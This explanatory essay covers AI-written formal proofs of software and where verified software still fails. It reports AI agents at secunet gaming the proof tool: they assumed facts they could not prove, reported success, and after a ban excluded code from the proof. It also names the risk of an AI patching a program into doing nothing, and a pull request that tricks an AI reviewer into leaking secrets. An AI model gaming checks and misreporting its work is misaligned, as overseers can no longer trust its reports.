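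Kleppmann and de Moura are right that a proof checker will reject invalid proofs. But it doesn't check whether the statement is worth proving, so an AI that is free to weaken the statement or add assumptions can get a worthless proof accepted. A rejected proof also doesn't show that the statement is false, so an AI may spend days trying to prove a false one.

### The Anthropic and Theorem project

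The largest test of these ideas so far is a project Anthropic published on 22 October. Anthropic's partner was Theorem, a start-up that sells verification and had four employees when VentureBeat profiled it. The two companies avoided writing specifications by reusing existing tests.

Many open-source libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes them continuously. Each library in the service comes with at least one fuzz test, a short program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. The project turned these tests into theorems as follows:

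1. A compiler combines the library and one of its fuzz tests into a single program for RISC-V, a relatively simple kind of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash whenever it misuses memory.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. It says that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer expects always to hold).
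3. Claude writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

A fuzzer may try billions of inputs, but a proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, a number with more than 150 million digits. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the proof establishes that too.

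In step 4, an AI could stop a program from crashing by patching it to do nothing. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave Claude credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of every patch.

In a few weeks, Claude proved such statements for 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, across 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical one has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One parser with 391 lines of code needed some 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because machine code has many more steps than source code. Nobody has to read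 these proofs, so their length matters mainly because producing and checking them costs money.

When a library had a flaw, the proof stalled, as the proof of `store_name` did. The project found hundreds of flaws this way. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Some of the others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. The researchers also planted seven bugs as a test. Attempted proofs caught all seven, while random testing missed five. Seven is a small sample, and natural bugs may differ from planted ones, but we should expect this result for bugs that break the stated property, because a valid proof can't exist while the bug is there.

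In a few cases, the project also covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That proof did not show that the description itself was right, so the researchers tested it by running 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

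### What the project cost

The number of tokens is a better measure of cost than the few weeks the project took, because a software maker can run many AI agents at once. Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation among the improvements this method needs. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project. If that figure and the 180 million lines are both right, Claude discarded more than four-fifths of what it wrote.

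At an assumed 12 tokens per line and $25 per million tokens, writing a billion lines would cost roughly $300,000, or about $2,400 per library. The model would also use tokens to reason and to read code and error messages, so the true cost could easily be ten times higher.

Even $24,000 per library would be far below the $4 million for seL4, but most of the new proofs show only that one use of a library never crashes, while the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. A volunteer maintainer couldn't pay $24,000, but it would be a bargain if one sponsor paid it for a library in billions of devices, because everyone else would benefit too.

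### Limits of the 239 proofs

The models assume a program with a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time, and a fixed amount of memory. They also assume static linking, in which the program contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most programs load shared libraries when they start, and most run on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. The proofs don't cover these ordinary versions, but they are still good evidence about them, because a flaw in the C source will usually affect every kind of processor.

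Anthropic is publishing the specifications Claude couldn't prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, so outsiders can check only about a quarter of them. Where Claude patched a library, the proof covers the patched version, not the one people have installed.

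The narrow choice of entry points is a bigger limit. Suppose the library in the stream example mistakenly compares `len` with `cap` instead of `cap − pos`. The second step of the invariant proof then fails, because a read can move `pos` as far as `pos + cap`. With a stream of 64 bytes, a program that reads 40 bytes twice will copy 16 bytes from beyond the end. But if the fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it, `pos` is 0 when it reads, so the read stays within the stream. Claude could prove that this test never crashes, and the library would still be vulnerable in ordinary use.

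Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with public proofs. On average, the fuzz tests called only 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. The figure was 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 58% for zlib. Even these figures overstate what the proofs cover, since a test may call a function in only one of the many ways allowed.

The researchers then had AI agents write broader tests, which treat the input as a list of instructions and make any permitted series of calls. These tests reached 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them exposed new bugs. Nobody has published proofs for them yet. Such proofs will be harder because the AI has to find invariants that hold after any series of calls, rather than follow one fixed route through the program. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two major encryption libraries, because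 each offers more than 2,000 functions and people couldn't properly review a test that large.

A maker that advertises one of these proofs should name the functions it covers, because "formally verified" could otherwise mean that only a twentieth of the library has been verified.

### Proofs for the processors people use

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for a program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover a run of an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to exit. The project had begun only in mid-September.

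Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which contains code heavily optimised for particular processors. Its function for comparing two pieces of text, for example, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version Zellic had to verify. In musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's project, the same function has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. Glibc also executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl before the program's own code begins.

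The proof assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as the program behaves as specified once its own code begins. The result is good evidence that such proofs are possible on x86, but it doesn't yet show that they take little effort.

Google DeepMind has proved much more about a program that people already rely on. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in Signal. They worked on unmodified code, compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors found in phones. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals someone's current keys still can't read their earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. A program could violate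 either property without crashing, so Anthropic's method would have covered them only if a fuzz test happened to check for them.

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, three times the length of seL4's entire C code, and people must get those lines right. That still takes a great deal of human judgement, although the processor descriptions can be reused for other programs.

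### Bugs that turned up during attempted proofs

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has compared verification with ordinary AI review on the same code. A blockchain is a shared record of payments that nobody can reverse, so bugs can be very expensive. The company began verifying the riskiest parts of its software in early 2025, and in June 2026 it asked Claude Opus 4.8 to look for bugs its engineers already knew about.

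One of these had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The software processes payments in parallel to save time, so it works with account balances that another payment may still change. It's supposed to record any assumption about a balance and redo the work if that assumption is wrong. A new safety check read balances without properly recording these assumptions, so a payment could pass the check even though the account couldn't cover the fee.

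Claude missed the bug in repeated reviews of the code. The company then gave Claude a formal specification of the function and asked for a sketch of a proof, but the sketch it produced was bogus. When the company asked it to look for a case that violated the specification, Claude found the bug. A precise statement of what the code should do was enough to find the bug without a completed proof.

Another bug was in C++ code that reads two neighbouring blocks of 32 bytes as one block of 64. This is unsafe because the rules of C++ let a compiler assume that code reading from one array never continues into the next, and the compiler may optimise the program on that basis. Category Labs wrote a small program with a similar mistake and compiled it with GCC, a standard compiler. The program set a number in memory to 0 but reported that it was still 123, and GCC had given no warning. Claude missed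 the bug in Monad's code even when the company told it to look for violations of the C++ rules. The engineers found it while trying to prove the function correct.

This is a small set of trials, and Category Labs chose bugs that it already knew verification could expose. The advantage may also shrink as AI models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 found one design flaw in March only when it attempted a proof, while Opus 4.8 found the same flaw in June by ordinary review. The company can't rule out that the newer model had learned about the flaw in training.

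Still, the results suggest a cheap way to improve AI checks. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks an AI for counterexamples, fixes what it finds, and only then attempts a proof. Proofs often take its agents days, and agents can waste that time trying to prove something false. A maker that can't afford the proof could stop before that step. Its program would remain unverified, but the search for counterexamples would probably still find bugs that an ordinary review had missed.

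CPython is the program that runs most Python code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy its functions into Lean, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove facts about the copies. The agents have covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory. The proofs are about the copies, so a proof could be wrong about CPython itself if the tests missed a difference.

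### Writing new code with its proof

Existing code is harder to verify than it needs to be because it wasn't written with proofs in mind. An AI that writes both the code and the proofs can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote encryption and secure-communication software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language for industries such as aviation, where safety standards already give credit for proofs.

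The collection has 77,700 lines of code, nearly all written by AI, and SPARK's proof tool confirmed all 49,280 of the facts it needed to check. For most of the code, the proofs show only that certain run-time errors can't occur, such as overflowing a number or reading outside an array. For some of the encryption code, including AES, they also show that it computes the right result. Some defects passed every proof because the specification was wrong or incomplete, and ordinary tests caught them.

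The agents also bypassed parts of the proof. When one couldn't prove some of the facts, it set the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents began excluding parts of the code from the proof. Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if someone other than the agents controls what the checker may assume. In Philipp's project, this was a human supervisor, who gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

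Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. For one of them, an encryption method called FrodoKEM, Philipp compares the work with that of a junior developer. The comparison is one of three that give some idea of how much human time AI saves:

| Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM in SPARK | about 6 weeks | about 6 hours of supervision |
| Memory-safety checker for the Move language (Lean) | 5 to 6 months, estimated | 27 working days |
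| Proof that Monad payments can cover their fees (Category Labs) | 4 person-weeks | under 1 person-week, estimated |

The savings range from about fourfold to fortyfold. For FrodoKEM, the figure is twentyfold once Philipp counts the time spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents. Only the FrodoKEM row compares two finished pieces of work, and different people did them. I don't expect these ratios to carry over to a browser, but they're large enough that past effort is no longer a good guide to how much work it takes to verify small, well-defined programs.

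Cryptography is probably the best case for formal verification, since published standards already define the right answer. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by AI, has proofs for every algorithm it offers on six types of processor. The proofs also show that an attacker can't learn a secret key by measuring how long the code takes, whereas Philipp could only test for this.

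### How much software is within reach

Measured in lines of code, the new proofs cover very little of the software in use. Anthropic's project, the largest verification project so far, covers 239 programs of about 18,000 instructions each, or roughly 4.3 million instructions in total. If a line of C becomes about four instructions, that is around a million lines, and fewer in practice because many of the programs share code. The 50 open-source projects that Antiproof scanned have 136 million lines, so Anthropic's project covers less than 1% as much code.

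AI could now verify considerably more software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines a fairly safe bet for verification, though still expensive, and expects programs of over a million lines to need major advances. The 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues examined average about 35,000 lines, and all are under 200,000. Firefox and the Linux kernel are each far over a million.

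Suppose a typical computer has 300 million lines of code, including 500 libraries that average 35,000 lines each. Those libraries would total 17.5 million lines, or about 6%. The inputs are guesses, and anything from 2% to 15% would be reasonable. For most of the library code, the realistic goal is a proof that it can't crash or misuse memory in the ways the specification covers. Proving that software does everything its users need is feasible for a much smaller share.

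That small share can matter a lot, because attackers don't target all code equally. Libraries that open images, unpack files or check signatures constantly handle data from strangers, and the same library may be in thousands of products. Apple's newly verified encryption code is a tiny part of its operating systems, but it runs on 2.5 billion devices, as Reinhardt reports.

Concurrency, as well as size, is an obstacle to verifying the rest. Most large programs have several threads, and a proof has to hold for every order in which their steps might happen. Two threads with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two with 20 steps each in about 138 billion. Proofs can handle this by reasoning about which thread may use which data, but finding the right invariants is much harder than for single-threaded code. Category Labs has proved that an earlier version of its parallel payment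 system gives the same results as processing payments one at a time. It had to simplify the code first, and the proof doesn't cover changes since February 2025.

Another obstacle, related to that delay, is that software keeps changing. A proof about a compiled program covers only that exact program, so even compiling the same source code with a new version of the compiler may require another proof. AI agents can often reuse most of the old proof, but for a browser that changes every day, updating the proof would need to become nearly automatic.

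Many programs also lack a specification. All developers agree that a program shouldn't overflow its buffers, so Anthropic could generate hundreds of statements without asking anybody. There is no universal rule for who may approve an invoice or see a patient's file. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. For ordinary business software, much of that work is asking people what they want, and they may disagree.

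Finally, somebody has to put the verified version into use. A maintainer may reject a patch that a proof depends on, or a company may keep the old library because another product needs it.

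## How formally verified software still fails

A company that installs verified software can still be hacked. A proof rules out only the failures its specification prohibits, only in the code it covers, and only while its assumptions hold. In most known failures, the flaw was outside what the proof covered.

### Flaws underneath the proof

Lean is both a proof language and a programming language. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and to prove facts about it. One of the main theorems is that when lean-zip compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses it, the result is exactly the original.

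*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified, and then told Claude to attack the remaining code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing over 105 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files based on old zlib flaws.

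Claude found no memory-safety flaws in the verified code. But it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that reserves memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this by claiming to contain that much compressed data. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and try to read a vastly larger amount into them. This is the same kind of mistake as in `store_name`, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had it. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out.

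The malicious file got that far because lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files, never compared the claimed size with the real one. Files with slightly less extreme claimed sizes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. The theorem about compressing and decompressing wouldn't have helped either, since it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce.

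The proofs are probably not the only reason for the clean result in the verified code. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed it to Lean's type system, a set of rules that the compiler enforces on every Lean program. The unverified parser had no memory-safety flaw of its own either. Code written in a memory-safe language without proofs might have done nearly as well on this test.

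The verified C compiler CompCert has a similar record. When researchers tested it in 2011, they found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes two other bugs. In one, the compiler wrote −44,432 into a 16-bit instruction field, which can hold nothing lower than −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor set no limit on this number because its developers assumed that the next tool would reject one that didn't fit. In the other, a version for a different processor printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The proof was sound in both cases, but it relied on wrong assumptions about the surrounding tools.

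*The Last Mile* (2019) points out that engineers usually compile verified C libraries with unverified compilers such as GCC, because the compiled code runs faster. Proofs about the compiled program, like those in the Anthropic and Theorem project, don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they still rely on a model of the processor.

Most models also leave out some of a real processor's behaviour, such as the slight changes in its power use depending on the data it handles. Buterin notes that an attacker a few metres away who records these differences over hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to work out the secret key. Some proofs cover such attacks by assuming that the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit. But a signal that depends on how a value changes can reveal both the old value and the new one, so a single observation may tell the attacker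 more than the proof assumes.

### Claims wider than the proof

Users often don't know which parts of a "verified" product have proofs. Projects at Google and Signal use libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that its code for ML-DSA, a method of signing data, could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The mistake was in a version for ARM processors that lack instructions for SHA-3, a standard way to compute a digital fingerprint of data. Cryspen hadn't finished the proofs for that version.

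Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software collected this and other cases in *Verification Theatre* (2026). Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports that, of thirteen issues in Cryspen's libraries, nine were in code outside the verified part and four were in the specifications and proofs. Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", a statement that Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and disputes. The nine issues are consistent with Cryspen's statement, but the distinction doesn't help a user whose program crashes or computes the wrong signature. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan writes that the company has always explained the limits of verification to customers, but has begun revising its documentation to make them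 clearer.

Kobeissi then examined hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust code into the proof language F\*. Engineers prove facts about the translation, so the proofs apply to the real program only if the translation is faithful. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, argues that sometimes it isn't, and gives five example programs with gaps that ordinary tests would miss. Three of the five passed F\*'s full verification, according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026):

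- A program for Ed25519, another signature method, should set one bit of the secret key to 0. It sets the bit to 1, and the next line tells the proof tool to assume that the bit is 0. The tool now has two contradictory facts, from which logic allows it to prove anything, so every later check in the function passes. The compiled program ignores the assumption and still produces valid signatures.
- A program for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys, does arithmetic that could overflow if another part of the program misuses it. In the translation, the program would stop. In the version that users normally install, the number wraps around and the program continues with a wrong result.
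- A program for the ChaCha20 cipher rotates the bits of certain numbers by 16 places. The proof library records only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, so a program that rotated by 15 places would pass the same checks.

The first example is the most worrying, because AI agents under pressure to finish a proof have already tried something similar, as Philipp found at secunet. But it's fairly easy to catch, since a reviewer can search the code for assumptions. The third is less serious than it sounds, because a program that rotated by the wrong amount would immediately fail the standard tests for ChaCha20.

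Kobeissi wrote all five programs to demonstrate the gaps, so they don't show flaws in products that people use. Symbolic Software also confirms that hax works as promised for simple functions whose loops run a fixed number of times. Some of the gaps are easy to close, and one needs only a one-line fix. To close others, Cryspen would have to make hax translate the output of a later stage of the Rust compiler.

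Developers can avoid much of the confusion by stating what they have proved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), for example, lists the facts that its AI system assumes, and says that the proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. A buyer can then check which version a product contains.

Keles would go further and abolish the phrase "formally verified software", so that people have to say which properties of which program they have verified. People used to assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a useful proof, because specialists had spent years on it and staked their reputations on the result. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. Nobody can scrutinize that much work as closely, so the label alone is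 now much weaker evidence of a useful proof.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

Even with full coverage and a sound trusted base, the specification itself may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give a small example in which someone asked an AI model to express a mistaken piece of arithmetic in Lean:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ = 5 and 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. But the model's statement required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false conclusion follows from it. A proof checker will accept the theorem, even though it doesn't answer the original question.

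Specifications for real programs can also be wrong without automatic checks detecting it. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced one very close to the model in a well-known academic paper. Claude's model passed every automatic check but had little to do with how Etcd works.

Another AI-written model described ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers. The computers vote for a leader and may change their votes. ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each computer, but the model kept them all, so if a computer switched its vote from A to B, the model would count both. Proofs about this model would describe elections that can't happen in the real program. In the same benchmark, the best AI models' specifications were almost always grammatically correct but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

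AI reviewers catch only some of these mistakes. In a study of specifications for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. People make such mistakes too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

A practical defence is to describe the goal in several ways and check that they agree. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. A single ordinary test, such as sorting 3, 1, 2, reveals the omission, and a developer can then require the output to contain the same items as the input. Buterin recommends writing a slow, readable version of a program alongside the fast one and proving that they always give the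 same result. The proof won't reveal a mistake that both versions share. Buterin accepts that ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's software could all contain the same fatal flaw, but considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

### When an assumption stops being true

Saxe describes a program that fails despite having a correct specification and a valid proof. The program downloads data from trusted websites and executes it. The theorem is that executing safe data can't read secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges. An attacker takes over one of the websites and replaces the data with malicious data. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because it only covers safe data.

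The program's author could require a digital signature on each download, which would stop an attacker who controls only the website, but not one who has also stolen the signing key. Checking that the data is safe before executing it would be better, but such a check is very hard to write when the data is itself a program. The most robust repair is to execute the data in a sandbox that has no access to secrets or protected files. A proof about the sandbox can then cover all data, which removes the assumption that the data is safe.

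Random number generation is a real example of the same problem. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) describes a verified program that generates the random numbers used for secret keys. Its appendix raises the possibility that the device meant to supply the program with truly random data supplies almost entirely predictable data instead. An attacker could then guess the keys, even though every step of the program was correct.

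Something similar happened to unverified software in 2006, when a developer of the Debian operating system removed a line from OpenSSL to silence a warning. This reduced the real randomness behind some keys to about 15 bits, which leaves 32,768 (2¹⁵) possibilities. A computer can try that many very quickly. A proof about OpenSSL might have made the developer more careful, but only if the developer had known about it.

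### Unwritten rules and stolen passwords

Some rules are never written into the program or its specification. In another of Saxe's examples, a hospital's rule is that only doctors with US citizenship may see certain patient records, but the program also shows them to nurse practitioners with US citizenship. An AI reviewer might question the nurse practitioners' access, but only the hospital can say whether they should have it. A formal proof might confirm that the program shows the records to exactly those two groups, even though showing them to nurse practitioners breaks the hospital's rule.

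Keles expects this problem to get worse the closer software is to its users. A database has a fairly precise job, like a car's engine, while a user interface is more like the seat, whose comfort depends on taste, so no formula can define the right answer. Developers can still prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a "delete" button always asks for confirmation, but not that the whole interface is correct.

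Many attacks don't need a software flaw. A formally verified login system will admit a thief with a stolen password, because its specification is to admit anyone with the right password. Saxe imagines an AI worm that persuades people to hand over their passwords and card details, uses these to rent more computers, and spreads from there. Fixing every software bug wouldn't stop it, but requiring a second form of identification or limiting what each account can do would help.

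Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists recent breaches in which, it argues, "the code did what it was written to do". Attackers entered the cloud company Vercel through another firm's AI tool that had too much access. The cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers took over the only outside system that checked its messages and used it to sign a forged one. At Lovable, which hosts its customers' projects, any user could read any other user's project. This last case looks like an ordinary access-control flaw, so the quoted description doesn't really fit it.

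Runtime Verification, which sells verification, concludes that formal methods are the answer because writing a specification forces people to name everything they trust. This is partly right, since an engineer who has to write "we assume that this one system never signs a forged message" may decide to require two systems. But the improvement comes from the second system, which the engineer could have added after an hour's discussion without proving anything.

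### What proofs still achieve

Proofs are still useful despite these failures. The bugs found in lean-zip and in the tests of CompCert were in the unproved parts, while the proved parts held up well. If a proof covers the code that users run, its assumptions hold, and its specification rules out a flaw, then that code doesn't have the flaw. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on the specification and the trusted base instead of the whole program.

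The trusted base is a single point of failure, but many programs share it, so an improvement to it benefits them all. The overflow in Lean's runtime threatened every program that relied on the affected function, and one fix can protect them all once their developers rebuild them. A fix for `store_name`, by contrast, protects only the programs that contain it.

Attempted proofs also expose bugs that ordinary tests miss, as they did at Category Labs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one such bug in Rust code for SHA-3. The code produces its output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program asks for output in several instalments, one of them may begin partway through a block, with three bytes left, for example. The code writes those three bytes, then copies the following whole blocks to the start of the output instead of after the third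 byte. This overwrites the three bytes and leaves some of the output wrong.

The natural tests to write ask for all the output at once, which never triggers this bug. But two important cryptographic methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, ask for output in instalments. The proof got stuck on this case, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

According to AdaCore, which sells tools for the SPARK language, the chip maker NVIDIA proves that selected modules are free of overflows and invalid memory accesses. The rest of the program can be in C or another language. A flaw there can still corrupt the memory that the verified modules use, so the boundary between verified and unverified code needs careful review.

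### Cheaper protections

Much of the security benefit of proofs comes from preventing memory-safety flaws, and there are other ways to do that. A memory-safe language checks each access to memory, either before the program runs or while it is running. A sandbox limits what a program can do after an attacker has taken control of it. Binary hardening adds checks to a program that is already compiled, so that it stops if it is about to jump somewhere its authors didn't intend. The oversized name from the `store_name` example shows the differences:

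| Protection | What happens when the oversized name arrives | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | The program refuses to copy the name, and usually stops | Crash the program, or use mistakes in its logic |
| Sandbox | The attacker may take control of the program but not the whole computer | Read or change anything the program itself can |
| Binary hardening | The overflow happens, but the program stops before following the attacker's address | Crash the program, or alter data without redirecting it |
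| Repaired code with a proof | The program rejects the name and keeps running | Anything the specification doesn't rule out |

The proof gives the best result, since the program keeps working. But sandboxing and binary hardening don't require anyone to work out what the program is for or write a specification of it, which is a large practical advantage. Binary hardening doesn't need the source code either, so it may be one of the few options for old software whose maker has disappeared. Saxe says that such methods go back at least 25 years and aren't perfect, because a tool has to guess which jumps the programmers intended. AI may improve those guesses.

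Memory-safe languages are an obvious choice for new code, but rewriting old code can be expensive and may introduce new mistakes. These languages also help some programs much more than others. By Stenberg's estimate, Rust would have prevented only 17% of curl's vulnerabilities this year, and a proof that curl never misuses memory would not have prevented most of the others either.

Sandboxes work best when designers expect programs to fail. On one of its platforms, Microsoft allows only one background program to manage the network, and the platform's designers assume that an attacker already controls one of the applications. A proof may be most useful for the sandbox itself, because the sandbox has to work.

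### Buterin's secure core

Buterin proposes combining these methods. Software would have a small "secure core" that controls everything else, surrounded by less trustworthy programs in sandboxes, each with only the permissions it needs. The core still protects the user if an outer program fails. Because the user could lose everything if the core itself fails, developers should keep it as small as possible and use AI to verify it. Buterin's candidates for secure cores include at least part of the operating-system kernel, computer hardware, systems for connected devices, and Ethereum itself.

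Buterin strongly supports formal verification but doesn't want it for everything. He expects AI to produce a lot of careless code, and accepts this for the outer programs when the bugs are minor, since software with minor bugs is often better than none.

The proposal uses proofs where they are most valuable, which is when the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. For example, the rule that one program must not read another's memory is short, but a kernel needs thousands of lines of code to enforce it. The core should also change rarely. Donaldson reports that seL4's developers needed about a person-year to verify their kernel again after adding one feature. AI should reduce that work a lot, but people still need to review the specification each time the core changes.

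An example with invented numbers shows how much a core can achieve. Suppose a hospital computer runs 50 programs, one of which manages patient records, and each has a 10% chance per year of falling to an attacker. If any program can read everything on the computer, the chance that the attacker reaches the records is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. Now suppose that a verified core separates the programs, and that the core itself fails with a probability of 1% per year. The attacker has to break either the records program or the core, so the chance falls to

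1 − 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 11%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the records program. Making the core perfect would still leave a total risk of 10%, whereas cutting the records program's risk from 10% to 2% would reduce the total to about 3%. The core can't stop an attacker who controls the records program from reading the records, because that program needs access to them to work.

This is the main weakness of Buterin's proposal. The outer programs often hold the things people most want to protect, such as medical records, emails and bank accounts. Designers can sometimes split these programs up so that, for example, the part that opens attachments can't read the whole mailbox. But some part has to decide who may see what, and that part needs careful review and often an AI check. For medical records, a proof would help if the hospital could say exactly what its access rules are.

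### Which software needs a proof

Software in general can be good enough without formal verification. Many programs have no complete specification to verify against, and some of the most damaging attacks don't exploit a software flaw. For an ordinary program with limited permissions, money is usually better spent on a memory-safe language and a good sandbox than on formal verification.

The claim is much stronger for a small core that many programs depend on, especially if its main job is easy to state. Developers who design a new kernel, sandbox or cryptographic library should now expect to verify at least its most important properties, unless they have a good reason not to. They also need to test the finished system, because the proof could rest on a wrong specification or a faulty runtime.

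But even for cores, it's too early to reject all unverified software. Most computers run large kernels that nobody has fully verified, and few buyers could do without them. Verified replacements are also slow to gain users. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, yet few people use it, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to work with it.

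## Effects on company rules and the software supply chain

Verified replacements may take years to gain users, but a company can ask for an AI check of its software now. Few organisations have publicly required such checks. Most public examples are products on sale, advice from industry groups, and changes one company made to how it works. Companies rarely publish their internal rules, so more of them may require AI checks than is publicly known.

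### What companies and projects have adopted

An AI at OpenAI can block code from the company's engineers, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). This is the clearest public example of a compulsory AI check, though the AI may judge the code's general quality as well as its security.

The data-protection company Rubrik rebuilt its code review after the AI model Mythos found more potential problems than the company wanted to handle by adding reviewers, according to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026). Rubrik's team gave the model information about the business and its security needs, scanned whole collections of code, and aimed later scans at patterns found in the early ones. The team decided not to automate every repair.

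Other companies can buy a similar check. Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a pull request, which somebody reviews before merging it into the main code. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Security can now search GitHub pull requests for vulnerabilities and recommend repairs. A company that buys the tool has a rule only if a failed check stops the merge. It then has to decide who may overrule the AI, because false alarms would otherwise hold up good code.

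Automatic checks probably work better than telling programmers to be careful. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The figures appear in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by SRLabs, a security firm that sells code audits.

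But an AI reviewer also gives attackers a new target. It reads text from strangers and often has access to passwords and other secrets that the project uses to build its software. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request can trick the reviewer into leaking those secrets or altering the build. A project that accepts changes from the public should therefore run the reviewer without access to secrets or permission to change anything.

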